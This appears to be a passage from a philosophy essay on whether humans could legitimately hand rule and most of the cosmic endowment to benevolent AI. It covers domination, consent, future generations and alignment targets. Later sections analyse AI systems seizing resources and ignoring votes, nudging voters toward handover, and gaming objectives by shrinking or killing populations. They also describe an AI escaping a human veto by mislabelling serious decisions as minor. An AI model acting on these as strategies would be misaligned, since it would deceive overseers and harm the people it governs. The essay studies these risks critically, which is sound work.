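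Pettit can reply that people who have not organised are not yet an agent that could dominate anyone, and that the law would punish the passer-by for pushing people. He also proposes a modest test, by which people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. But the law protects people only because police, jurors and neighbours are disposed to uphold it. If their goodwill can make someone free, it is not obvious why the AI's goodwill cannot.

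One possible answer is that a free person does not depend on any single agent's will. Suppose a coup needs ten generals, each with an independent one in ten chance of joining, so the chance that all ten join is one in ten billion. Now suppose a single AI has the same chance of turning on humans. People are equally safe in both cases, but in the first, no one person's decision could end everyone's freedom. Readers who see no difference between the cases have reason to side with Carter and Kramer. Those who think people are freer in the first case can keep Pettit's idea if they treat domination as a matter of degree. Rule by AI systems that hold 99.99% of resources would then be an extreme case of domination, since no combination of humans could resist it.

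### The handover dispute of late 2026

In the last months of 2026, people in the AI industry began to argue in public about whether to accept rule by a benevolent AI. In October, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at the AI company OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard about a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. Ball rejects the consensus, and in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball 2026), an essay adapted from the lecture, he presents his views as his own rather than OpenAI's.

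Scott Alexander defended a version of handover the same month in *Against Against Handover*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism, the view that AI should succeed humans as rulers of Earth even at the expense of human interests. Supporters of handover put human interests first and think that aligned AI systems in positions of control might serve those interests best. Alexander argues that the state is a service provider, and that if a trustworthy machine can provide the service better, people may automate it as they would any other.

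The five proposals in his essay are, from weakest to strongest, Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first name alludes to the ideology of Kemal Atatürk, Turkey's founder, in whose name the Turkish army several times removed elected governments. Claude is an AI model made by Anthropic. In political philosophy, a night watchman is a state that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. Such a limited ruler can still rank as stronger than a president, because how much a ruler does is separate from how easily people can remove it. On Pettit's view, a night watchman that nobody could dismiss would be more of a master than a president who ran everything but had to win re-election.

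Alexander prefers the fifth proposal. If people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". This goes well beyond automating a service, because someone who hires a builder still chooses what to build and can hire another if the work is bad. Citizens likewise decide what the state is for and who should pay for it. The comparison with services therefore supports letting AI systems carry out public decisions under a contract that people can end, but it gives little support to letting one of them choose the goals permanently.

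Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, objects to the loss of self-determination. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), she describes people in such a future as comfortable inhabitants of a civilisation "whose direction is no longer ours to decide". She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or at what point most of humanity would have consented. She also doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. If we assume the AI is reliably kind, we can set that doubt aside, but her points about democracy and consent still apply.

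Jack Despain Zhou's objection would apply even to a perfectly built AI. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) argues that every person and every society is a coalition of competing wills, so there is no single human will for an AI to carry out, and no settlement can let every will win. Zhou writes that a permanent peace has "permanent losers who are right to reject their own disempowerment". Alexander could answer that some people also lose under existing governments, and that a wise AI might leave fewer losers. That is a good answer about the number of losers, but those people could not try again, as they can under existing governments.

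Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes handover but thinks every alternative on offer is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. He discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal to keep humans in control by using AI to monitor AI, with aligned systems staying ahead of misaligned ones. This would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz concludes that the AI companies know handover is unwanted and have no better plan.

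Company leaders have mostly opposed handing society over to AI. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios, quotes Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

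Mills also reported that some employees at Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She linked this view to earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who had said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people will want to turn decisions over to AI. He had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they decide less well. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He also distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

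Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's disavowal fits what he has consistently said in public. The nearest thing to a counterexample Mowshowitz found was a 2023 slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and he doubts that the company fully approved it.

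Amodei's distinction is a good one, and Pettit's idea of control helps explain it. A passenger in a self-driving car chooses where to go and can get out, so the car does not govern her. The distinction is harder to apply when the task is governing. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. A system could complete that task from beginning to end, and the result would settle how everyone lived. Wang and Altman's statements have a similar gap, because people can keep formal agency over the future while AI systems make more and more of the decisions that shape it.

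### Who would have to agree

Consent would not make people free in Pettit's sense, since a slave who chose her master is still a slave. But her consent might mean that nobody has wronged her. Whether consent could make a handover to AI legitimate depends first on whose consent is needed.

If a handover to AI needs everyone's consent, it will never happen. Even if only one person in a million refused, there would be 8,000 refusals in a population of eight billion, and Zhou has already written "I do not consent". John Locke avoided the need for unanimity by arguing that once people consent to join a political society, its majority may act for all of them. But humanity has never formed such a society, and no majority has approved a handover. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) similarly complains that nobody voted for the race to build AI that can replace people.

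If 60% of people voted to accept rule by a benevolent AI, the decision would bind the 3.2 billion who voted against it. Majorities often bind dissenters, but part of the justification is that the losers can campaign and perhaps win next time. That part of the justification does not apply to a vote to give up power forever, because there would be no later vote on the matter.

The majority might not need to bind the others. Under allocation C, an equal division of humanity's 400,000 galaxies would give the dissenters 160,000, where they could govern themselves. The 60% could live under AI rule in the rest. This would be fairer than imposing one arrangement on everyone, though the dissenters would still depend on AI systems to leave them alone. If humans had only Earth, the two groups would share the same climate, oceans and sky, so separating them would be much harder.

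A defender of handover could appeal instead to what people would agree to if they understood everything the AI understood. Such hypothetical agreement is useful evidence about what would be good for them, but as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out, a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". A dentist may not pull a patient's tooth just because she would have agreed if she had studied dentistry.

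### People born afterwards

Thomas Jefferson raised the problem of later generations in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead about 19 years later, and concluded that every law and constitution should lapse after 19 years unless the living renewed it. No country has followed this advice, and doing so would make long-term projects difficult. But people who inherit a constitution can usually amend it, or at worst overthrow it, while people born after a permanent handover to an AI could do neither.

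The generation that agreed would soon be a tiny minority of those affected. If eight billion people are born each century, the eight billion who voted are about 1% of everyone who has lived under the arrangement after 10,000 years, and about 0.01% after a million. (These figures would be higher if the voters lived for thousands of years, but even then, nobody born later would have voted.)

In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), David Hume argued that people do not consent to a government merely by staying under it. He compared them to a man whom others carried onto a ship while he slept. The man's staying aboard doesn't show that he consents to the captain's rule, because he could leave only by leaping into the ocean. The same objection seems to apply to the argument that later generations would consent to an AI's rule by staying and accepting the benefits. Someone born under AI systems that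 control nearly everything within reach has even fewer places to go.

A defender can point out that refusing to hand over control would also bind later people, who might inherit wars and diseases that an AI would have prevented, without having been asked. Parfit's non-identity problem provides a second defense. A handover would change who met whom and when they had children, so within a few generations entirely different people would be born. They would owe their good lives to the handover and could not say that it had made them worse off. Both points are important if the complaint is about welfare. But a person can object to having no say in her own government without claiming that she would have been better off under another one. A generation that kept control could also leave its descendants free to hand it over themselves.

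### Agreement under influence or pressure

AI systems could also help produce the agreement that puts them in power. Suppose 48% of voters favour a handover and AI assistants persuade one opponent in 12. Support rises to about 52%, and the proposal passes.

That is not necessarily a defect, because voters are supposed to change their minds when they hear good arguments. One test is whether they would still agree if they knew how they had come to their view. A voter who has read the case for handover and checked its claims can pass this test, but one whose assistant has spent years gently praising her for leaving decisions to it probably cannot. The test becomes hard to apply once people also rely on AI to tell them how they came to their views. Zhou complains that what he reads and hears increasingly sounds like Claude, and he fears that people will come to mistake its voice for their own.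 If that happened, a vote on whether to authorise an AI to rule might mostly record that AI's own views.

People may also consent under pressure. Teslo describes an employee of a leading AI company who did not want a benevolent AI to rule humanity but saw no other option and thought it much better than everyone dying. Consent given for such a reason can be valid. A patient who agrees to an operation because she would otherwise die has really agreed, and the surgeon does her no wrong. It would be different if the surgeon had given her the disease. Companies that ask people to accept AI rule as protection from dangerous AI would resemble that surgeon if they were building the dangerous AI themselves. Their responsibility would be smaller if rivals were going to build it anyway, though each rival could make the same argument.

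This kind of competition can also lead everyone to agree to something that nobody wants. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who writes as roon, who says that handover is easy to oppose in principle, but that organisations which give more of themselves to machines have been the ones that succeed. Suppose two rival countries each assign a value of 3 to a future in which both keep control, and 1 to a future in which both hand it over. If only one hands over control, it gets 4 because it outcompetes the other, which gets 0. Each country does better by handing over control whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. Their governments would have consented, but this would not show that they preferred the result to both keeping control.

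### Lending power and giving it away

Even free and informed agreement may have limits. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society should not enforce a contract in which a person sells himself into slavery. Society normally leaves people alone in their own affairs out of respect for their liberty, but this person is giving up all his future liberty, so the usual reason for respecting his choice doesn't apply. Mill wrote that the principle of freedom cannot require that someone be "free not to be free". He thought the point applied well beyond slavery, and that perhaps people should be able to withdraw from any agreement except one about money.

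Some philosophers disagree, including Robert Nozick, who believed that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. Humans under a kind AI would also keep far more freedom than a slave has, since they could still choose their work, their friends and how to spend their days. Mill's argument applies most directly to their power to govern themselves and to change their minds about who governs them. It does not show that they may never give up anything permanently. In Nozick's view, too, people can sell only themselves, so neither philosopher supports letting one generation give up its descendants' freedom.

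In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill also asked what society would be like under a good despot of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". He expected people's minds and characters to weaken, because nobody thinks hard about public questions without some prospect of influencing the answer. A kind AI might foresee this and leave people enough real decisions to prevent it, but it would then be ruling less. Mill did think a temporary dictatorship could be justified in an emergency, if the dictator used it to remove the obstacles to people's freedom.

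Temporary power avoids several problems with consent. If a handover lasted for 19 years and lapsed unless people renewed it, those who lost the vote could campaign for the next one, and most people would live to take part in several. People whose circumstances had pushed them into agreeing could reconsider once the danger had passed. People could also take back control because they wanted to run things themselves, even if they did not suspect the AI of anything.

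A legal right to take back power means little, however, if people can no longer use it. If AI systems ran the hospitals, courts and power stations for a century, there might be nobody left who knew how to run them. People could then refuse to renew the arrangement only in the sense that Hume's passenger could leave the ship, by leaping into the ocean. To keep the choice open, people would have to go on training judges and engineers they did not strictly need, and accept some worse decisions. Supporters of handover can fairly ask how many people would die as a result. Some patients would die, for example, if human surgeons had to practise on them to keep their skills.

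AI systems with nearly all the resources could also ignore the vote. Humans could take back control only if the systems were disposed to give it up, so in one sense they would still be relying on a kindly master. But an AI disposed to obey people's decisions differs from one disposed to do what is good for them, because the first carries out their decisions even when it thinks they are mistaken. Democracies already depend on something similar, because their armies could overthrow them but are disposed not to. Pettit could say that the humans were still dominated to some degree, but they would be much closer to his drinker, who can have her key back tomorrow, than to the slave.

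In the scenario, humans could have this kind of control over their own government, but not over the division of the endowment, which is permanent. The people alive at the handover could waive their own claims to the other galaxies, but not any claims their descendants may have. A defender of the division therefore has to show that it would be justified without anyone's consent, perhaps by what AI systems would do with the galaxies.

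## What the rest of the resources are used for

AI systems could use the other 99.99% of the cosmic endowment in very different ways without changing any human life. Suppose ten billion humans live at welfare level 90 on their small share, and the rest could support 10¹⁵ AI minds.

| Use of the other 99.99% | Example | Each human's welfare | Total welfare elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing of value | Unconscious machines build more of themselves | 90 | 0 |
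| Flourishing AI minds | 10¹⁵ minds at level 100 | 90 | 10¹⁷ |
| Suffering AI minds | 10¹⁵ minds at level −100 | 90 | −10¹⁷ |
| Goods that humans would endorse on reflection | Wildernesses, works of art, new kinds of happy creature | 90 | Depends on the goods |

Total human welfare is 9 × 10¹¹ in every row. If the AI minds flourish or suffer, human welfare is less than one part in 100,000 of the welfare at stake.

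Some theories of welfare imply that human lives would differ after all. If a person's life goes better whenever her desires come true, someone who wants nobody to be tortured is worse off in the future with suffering minds, even if she never hears about them. Parfit doubted this. He imagined meeting a sick stranger and hoping that the stranger recovers. If the stranger recovers but Parfit never finds out, it is hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's life better. If Parfit is right, whatever is good or bad about distant galaxies counts separately from human welfare. In the three-premise argument, it falls under premise 3, which denies that value lost elsewhere is serious enough to condemn the outcome.

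### Existential catastrophe without extinction

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares several definitions of the worst outcomes for the long-term future. Bostrom's definition covers the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's definition is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) counts inescapable dystopias among these outcomes, where civilisation survives "with little or no value".

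If unconscious machines fill almost every galaxy, the future as a whole may have little value, even if people live well and do not seem to be in a dystopia. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, counts a similar case as an existential catastrophe. In its example, a misaligned superintelligence creates a future of almost no value but conserves humans, as humans have conserved giant pandas.

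Whether this is right depends on what "potential" means. Greaves suggests measuring it by expected value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability. She objects to defining it as the value of the best future still possible, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. In her example, a global dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing seems to be a catastrophe, yet the best future is still possible.

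Suppose a future in which all resources are well used is worth 100, and the expected value of the future is 50 before AI systems take control. If value is proportional to the resources that are well used, a future with thriving humans on 0.01% of them and unconscious machines on the rest is worth 0.01, so the takeover destroys 99.98% of the expected value. If flourishing minds fill the rest instead, the expected value doubles. Greaves accepts that, from an impartial point of view, intelligent and sentient AI could replace humans as the dominant species without an existential catastrophe. Even unconscious AI could do so if it created many other beings with good lives.

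People who think value has a ceiling would care less about how the rest of the resources are used. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people, with little suffering and no war. Few people would give up a guarantee of this for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. If nothing could be much better than the common-sense utopia, humans with 400,000 galaxies could achieve nearly all the value possible, and leaving the other galaxies empty would be a minor loss.

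Forethought finds it hard to defend the view that there is a limit to how much value happiness can add, partly because it makes the value of helping someone today depend on how well ancient peoples or distant aliens lived. Such a limit also wouldn't imply a limit on how bad suffering can be. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, so even people who don't mind if distant galaxies stay empty have reason to care whether they are filled with suffering.

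### Nesov's three levels

In *Levels of Doom*, Nesov separates eutopia, disempowerment and extinction. He thinks people often misunderstand each other because "doom" can mean either disempowerment or extinction. Someone who expects AI to spare humanity may dismiss warnings about extinction without asking whether disempowerment would also be bad. Others already feel disempowered and are content, so they see little difference between disempowerment and eutopia.

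Nesov's test for eutopia is whether biological humans have the resources and freedom to become far more capable beings themselves, with "no hard ceiling on relevance in the long run". They must be able to direct this growth, and those who prefer to stay as they are must also keep reasonable resources. An AI fails the test if it lets a few people grow into powerful but ornamental figures, or if it lets people die of old age against their will.

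If the human share permanently limits how far people can grow, all four futures in the first table count as disempowerment by Nesov's test. They differ widely on Greaves's measure, where the one with flourishing minds could rank near the top and the one with suffering minds far below extinction. Nesov asks what humans can become, while existential catastrophe concerns how much value the whole future contains. A future could therefore avoid existential catastrophe and still disempower everyone now alive.

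### Futures that are partly good

Bostrom also proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought argues that this is a good rule only if nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to ideal. In one of its examples, a strong world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction but make the future 5% worse forever. If a future in which humanity survives without the government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Following Maxipok would still mean choosing the government, because it removes the risk of extinction.

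Forethought expects many futures to be somewhere in between, because groups with different values may divide the resources. Distance may make star systems easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. Suppose flourishing minds occupy 30% of the galaxies, suffering minds occupy 10%, and the other 60% contain nothing of value. If happiness and suffering count equally, the future is worth 20% of the ideal. If suffering counts five times as much, it is worth −20%. Moving one percentage point from suffering to emptiness would affect 40 million galaxies, 100 times as many as humans have under allocation C.

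A division of resources also makes trade possible. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), people with ordinary values build a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way while total utilitarians take the other galaxies, and both groups get nearly everything they want. Humans with a small share could trade part of it for influence over what happens elsewhere. Suppose AI systems are indifferent to suffering, and preventing it would reduce their output by 0.001%. Humans could make up the loss with the output of about 40,000 galaxies, a tenth of the human share.

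But people who care about suffering are also vulnerable to threats. An AI system could threaten to create suffering minds unless humans handed over their galaxies. Forethought warns that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value, especially if suffering counts for more than happiness.

### What humans would endorse on reflection

People may not endorse the same goods on reflection, so a future full of goods that some would endorse might not be acceptable to others. They agree about health and wealth today largely because these are useful for many different purposes. Forethought expects this agreement to weaken once technology allows people to pursue each purpose to its limit. Even two people who decided that only pleasure mattered could disagree about which of countless possible experiences was best, and each might find the other's ideal universe nearly worthless.

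AI systems that tried to do what humans would endorse on reflection would have to choose whose conclusions to follow, or divide the galaxies among several views. Even with every human's approval, they could still do wrong. Forethought points out that people could design digital minds that never complained about servitude, even if it was bad for them.

### Minds that gain more from resources

The main reason to think that AI systems might deserve most of the endowment is that they could become what Shulman and Bostrom call super-beneficiaries. In 1974, Robert Nozick described a "utility monster", a being that gains so much from every sacrifice others make that utilitarians would have to give it everything. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could come to resemble this being in several ways, so the possibility does not depend on any one of them.

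The simplest use is copying digital minds, which can be done as soon as hardware is available, whereas raising a human to adulthood takes decades. Digital minds could also need far fewer resources to live. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy that supports one human for a month supports ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as many months of life.

A digital mind might also run fast enough to live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Doubling its speed takes about twice the hardware, so running faster doesn't produce more life from each unit of energy. But it lets an existing mind keep benefiting from more resources long after a human would have run out of uses for them.

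Designers could also make digital minds happier than humans. Hunger, boredom and habituation limit human pleasure. Evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, since a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them by as much. Engineered minds could have pleasures as intense as the worst human pains. If welfare means getting what one wants, designers could create minds whose wants are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist. Some philosophers would say that satisfying such a trivial wish doesn't benefit anyone.

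A future full of AI minds would not necessarily be a happy one. Cheap copying could push wages down to the bare minimum a digital mind needs, and owners might routinely delete older minds to make room for more productive ones. Copying and designing minds could also produce enormous amounts of suffering.

### A universal income, votes and the human share

Digital minds would strain institutions that treat everyone alike. Suppose a government can afford a basic income that just meets the needs of ten billion humans. If one million digital minds double every week, they pass 90 billion within 17 weeks. Splitting the same budget equally would then give each human a tenth of what they need, while a digital mind that needs 1/120 as much as a human would get 12 times what it needs. If the government instead spent the money wherever it supports the most life, the digital minds would receive all of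 it. With equal votes, they would also make up 90% of the electorate, so they could vote to change the payments or the property laws.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what rules people would accept for humans with the same abilities. If anyone could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, governments would probably limit births or require parents to set aside money for each child. If people could copy themselves, they might have to share their vote with their copies. In the example, 90 billion minds descended from one million originals would have a million votes in total. Sharing votes this way would protect humans, but a copy that had lived its own life for years could reasonably object to having 1/90,000 of a vote.

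Shulman and Bostrom also defend a protected share for humans as a compromise between moral views and a way to avoid conflict. They note that societies already support minorities with expensive needs, such as disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. But they warn that people have used similar defences of privilege to justify oppression.

Designers could make most digital minds happy and make them want to preserve the arrangement. Engineering someone's wishes to get their consent seems manipulative. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a digital mind may have no natural preferences, so its designers have to choose some. Human children do have natural preferences, so AI systems could not use this reply to justify raising them to want nothing beyond the human share.

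### Priority for groups

Ordinary prioritarianism gives humans little protection if AI systems can create enough happy minds. Group prioritarianism gives them more, because it adds up the welfare of each group and gives less weight to further benefits for groups with a higher total. Humans could then have a stronger claim to a galaxy than a huge AI population, even though the AI population would gain more from it.

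Suppose that there are two groups, humans and AI systems, and that each group's welfare is proportional to its resources. If AI systems get *k* times as much welfare as humans from the same resources, and *g* is the strength of priority in the usual prioritarian formula, the best division is

AI share / human share = *k*ᵉ, where *e* = (1 − *g*) / *g*

With *k* = 10,000, the human share is as follows:

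| *g* | Best human share |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 99% |
| 3 | 99.8% |

At *g* = 0.5, the result is allocation C. But the values of *g* that economists commonly use would produce almost any division between C and giving humans nearly everything. The result also depends on the number of groups. If AI systems formed 9,999 groups instead of one, the human share at *g* = 1 would fall from 50% to 0.01%.

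Another problem with group prioritarianism is that a miserable AI mind in a large and happy population could have a weaker claim to help than a comfortable human, because priority depends on a group's total welfare. Many people care about equality between groups because of what it does for their members, and they would think the miserable mind should have the stronger claim.

### Agar's reason not to create them

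Humans could avoid competing with super-beneficiaries by never creating them. Agar (2012) makes this argument in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* about "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than humans. He reasons that because rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more, beings with far greater minds would probably have a higher status than persons, even if humans could not understand why.

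People think it is permissible to sacrifice monkeys in medical research that benefits humans. Agar argues that post-persons might similarly be entitled to sacrifice humans. He assumes that post-persons would always treat humans as humans deserved, so humans could not complain about being sacrificed, but they could complain about the earlier decision to create beings whose needs took precedence over theirs. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, Agar concludes that people should avoid creating beings with such needs.

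Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, replies that humans often mistreat animals, so their record is poor evidence about post-persons who never mistreat anyone. He adds that morality might require post-persons to compensate humans for any harm. In this scenario, the guarantee of a good life already rules out the sacrifices Agar fears most, but humans would still lose the galaxies.

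Douglas also imagines a godlike observer who can add people to a world of only other animals. The animals would be worse off, but the people would often have rich lives, and adding them does not seem clearly wrong. By analogy, the lives of AI minds might justify some loss to humans. The analogy is imperfect because the observer gives up nothing, whereas humans who built AI would be deciding about their own future. Douglas also considers a case in which existing people can become post-persons themselves. This is easier to justify and resembles Nesov's eutopia.

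### Lives that nobody creates

Douglas's argument works only if creating a good life makes the world better. Person-affecting views deny this. In the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan, morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On such a view, galaxies that stay empty are no loss to the minds that might have lived there, because those minds never exist.

This weakens the objection to leaving the galaxies to unconscious machines, but it also weakens a common defence of excluding humans. AI systems could not justify taking the galaxies by pointing to the happy minds they would create there. Until those minds existed, they would have no claims to weigh against even a small benefit to living humans. Once they existed, they would have claims like anyone else's, and a few very fast minds might be able to use many galaxies.

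Shulman and Bostrom note that a strict person-affecting view has unwelcome results, such as giving people no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Weaker versions give existing people extra weight but still count future people. On other views, it is wrong to create miserable lives, but there is no duty to create happy ones. The future with suffering minds is then terrible, but the future with flourishing minds may be no better than one with empty galaxies.

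### If AI systems might not be conscious

Even if there is only a 1% chance that the 10¹⁵ minds at level 100 are conscious, their expected welfare is still 10¹⁵, more than 1,000 times that of all humans. Anyone who aims only to maximise expected welfare would give them the galaxies, despite a 99% chance that this would benefit no one.

Such a small chance is a weak basis for excluding people who are certainly conscious. Some philosophers think that an unconscious system with preferences could also have moral status, but that view is at least as controversial. AI systems could reduce the doubt by creating minds that closely resemble human ones, such as detailed simulations of human brains, although these might use resources less efficiently. They could also wait for more research on consciousness. If each year of delay loses less than a billionth of the endowment, as Greenblatt's estimate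 suggests, a thousand years of research would lose less than a millionth.

### Whether lost potential is anyone's complaint

Humanity's potential doesn't belong to any particular person, and everyone in this future lives well. *Democratising Risk* criticises existential risk research for relying on a "techno-utopian" idea of potential that doesn't represent most people's values. A woman who wants her grandchildren to be safe and happy may not care whether anyone settles another galaxy.

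Whether an outcome is an existential catastrophe may also depend on consent. Akova (2026) points out in *Not all extinctions are equal* that some people would not call an outcome an existential catastrophe if the people affected had agreed to it. On that view, a modest future might not be an existential catastrophe if the generation that chose it did so knowingly. But that generation's agreement would not excuse creating minds that suffer, because those minds would not have agreed to it.

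Even if nobody has a complaint about lost potential, the future might still be unacceptable. The philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last person alive destroying every plant and animal within reach. Many people think this would be wrong even though no other person would ever suffer from it. Likewise, wasting billions of galaxies might be wrong even if nobody had a claim to them. Premise 3 is only about complaints, so a defender of the three-premise argument also has to show that nothing else could make the outcome unacceptable.

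### When exclusion is a fair division

Unconscious machines that benefit no one have no claim to resources that competes with a human's. Their use of those resources therefore cannot justify permanently excluding humans, even if another galaxy would improve a human life only slightly.

Suffering minds don't justify excluding humans either. Their complaint is far more serious than the humans' complaint, but they need relief more than they need galaxies. Excluding humans could make things worse for them by removing people who might have intervened.

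If AI systems used the galaxies for goods that humans would endorse, humans would lose control of those resources but still get much of what they wanted that control for. This could be fair if the systems accommodated the different things people value. It would be less fair to people who wanted to grow beyond what the human share allows, because the systems would be pursuing everyone's goals except theirs.

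The best case for leaving nearly all resources to AI is that they would support flourishing AI minds. If there were enough of these minds, each with a claim equal to a human's, even an equal division among all minds would leave humans with a tiny share. This argument would not justify letting a few AI systems keep the galaxies for themselves, because it depends on the claims of all the minds who live there.

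It also matters whether those minds existed before the division. Suppose a farmer fences off a village's common pasture and raises a large family on it. The children have done nothing wrong and need somewhere to live, so the villagers may have to let them stay, but the villagers can still complain about what the farmer did. AI systems that seized the galaxies and then filled them with happy minds would be in the farmer's position. Humans might owe it to those minds to let them stay, and still have a complaint against the AI systems.

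## What each view asks an AI to be built to do

An alignment target is what developers build or train an AI system to pursue, protect or obey. Philosophers can leave a threshold vague, but developers who want an AI to protect it have to specify what the system will measure. A powerful system may then meet that specification in ways nobody intended.

### A floor with other goals above it

For a sufficientarian, an AI could have almost any goal *G* as long as it keeps every human at or above the threshold *T*:

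maximise *G*, subject to *wᵢ* ≥ *T* for every human *i*

*G* might be to create flourishing minds or to cover galaxies with unconscious machinery. If the negative thesis is true, humans have no complaint of distributive justice in either case. Under the shift thesis, *G* would have to include human welfare above *T*, at a reduced weight.

Most of what happens to humans depends on where developers set *T*. If *T* is subsistence, the AI could meet it by housing everyone in a shelter. If "enough" includes political freedom, the AI would need a separate minimum for each central area of life, as in Axelsen and Nielsen's account.

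No AI can guarantee that nobody will ever fall below the floor, so developers might tell it to make such failures as rare as possible. Suppose each person has a one in a billion chance of falling below the floor in any year. This would happen about ten times a year in a population of ten billion, but only about once in a thousand years in a population of a million. The AI could therefore make failures 10,000 times rarer by persuading people to have fewer children, and there would be no failures at all if no humans were left. Setting a minimum population would prevent this, but someone would have to choose the number.

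The AI also needs a way to measure welfare. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model an AI whose objective includes only one of two kinds of goods that humans need. The other kind uses resources without adding to the AI's score, so the AI provides as little of it as possible. Their examples include fresh water and oxygen, but in a comfortable future the missing good could be privacy or friendship. If the AI can't yet supply one kind without the other, it supplies both until it discovers how to separate them. A flawed measure could therefore work well for centuries before it failed.

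A measure can also include too much. Growiec and Prettner give the example of an addictive, bliss-inducing drug invented after developers fixed the AI's goals. A threshold defined by contentment would be especially vulnerable to this problem.

### A weighted sum of welfare

A prioritarian would build the AI to maximise the sum of *f*(*w*), which gives more weight to benefits for the worse off. If the population is fixed, its designers mainly have to choose how much priority to give the worse off and whose welfare to count. But an AI that controls nearly all resources can also influence how many people exist, and the usual formula then gives strange results.

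When *g*, the strength of priority, is above 1, the standard function is negative at every positive level of welfare. At *g* = 3, a person at level 90 contributes −1/16,200 and a person at level 10 contributes −1/200. Adding anyone lowers the total, however high their welfare, so the AI gets its highest score from an empty universe.

When *g* is below 1, the AI has the opposite incentive. At *g* = 0.5 the function is 2√*w*. Suppose there are 100 units of welfare to distribute. Giving all 100 to one person scores 20, while dividing them among 100 people at level 1 scores 200. The AI would therefore create as many people as it could, each with very little welfare.

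Developers could add a constant to *f*, so that lives above some chosen level count as gains and lives below it count as losses. The constant makes no difference when the population is fixed, but it largely determines how many people there will be when the AI controls the population's size.

Growiec and Prettner find a similar problem when they compare three objectives for an AI that can redistribute consumption and control population size.

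| Objective | What the AI cares about | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Utility and the number of people | A huge population with lives barely worth living |
| Average | Average utility, whatever the number of people | A small population |
| Worst-off | The person who consumes least | Equal consumption for everyone |

They warn that an AI with the average objective could keep the population small by "anything from birth control policies to outright killing". Their version of this objective also depends only on total consumption, not on how it is distributed, so the AI would have no reason to prevent one person from consuming nearly everything. Their general formula has one setting for aversion to inequality and another for the importance of population size. Prioritarianism lies between the extremes on the first setting, although the model uses consumption rather than welfare. They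 conclude that even if an AI's goals matched humanity's in principle, its settings would differ from those many individuals would choose, and the results could be bad for those people.

All three objectives concern humans only. If developers also counted conscious AI systems, an AI could raise its score by creating vast numbers of the simplest minds that met the definition of a being with welfare. If only humans counted, it could instead run low-compute simulations of human brains and argue that these simulations were human.

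### Limits on what an AI may decide

Relational egalitarians would focus more on what an AI may do without human agreement. Humans would need to be able to contest, veto and reverse its decisions. They would also need to own productive resources that the AI could not reassign, as in Rawls's property-owning democracy.

This target requires developers to define power. If they count only commands and force, the AI could still govern through prices, persuasion or its choice of which options people hear about. But counting every kind of influence would bar it from answering almost any question.

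An AI could also respect the veto while making it useless. If it makes a million decisions a day and a human council can review 100, the council sees 0.01% of them. Asking humans to approve everything would not solve this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could get them used to approving every request.

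The AI could instead refer only the decisions that would be hardest to undo, but it might label a serious decision as minor. Suppose auditors check 100 of the million decisions at random. If the AI has mislabelled 1% of them, the auditors have a 63% chance of finding at least one that day:

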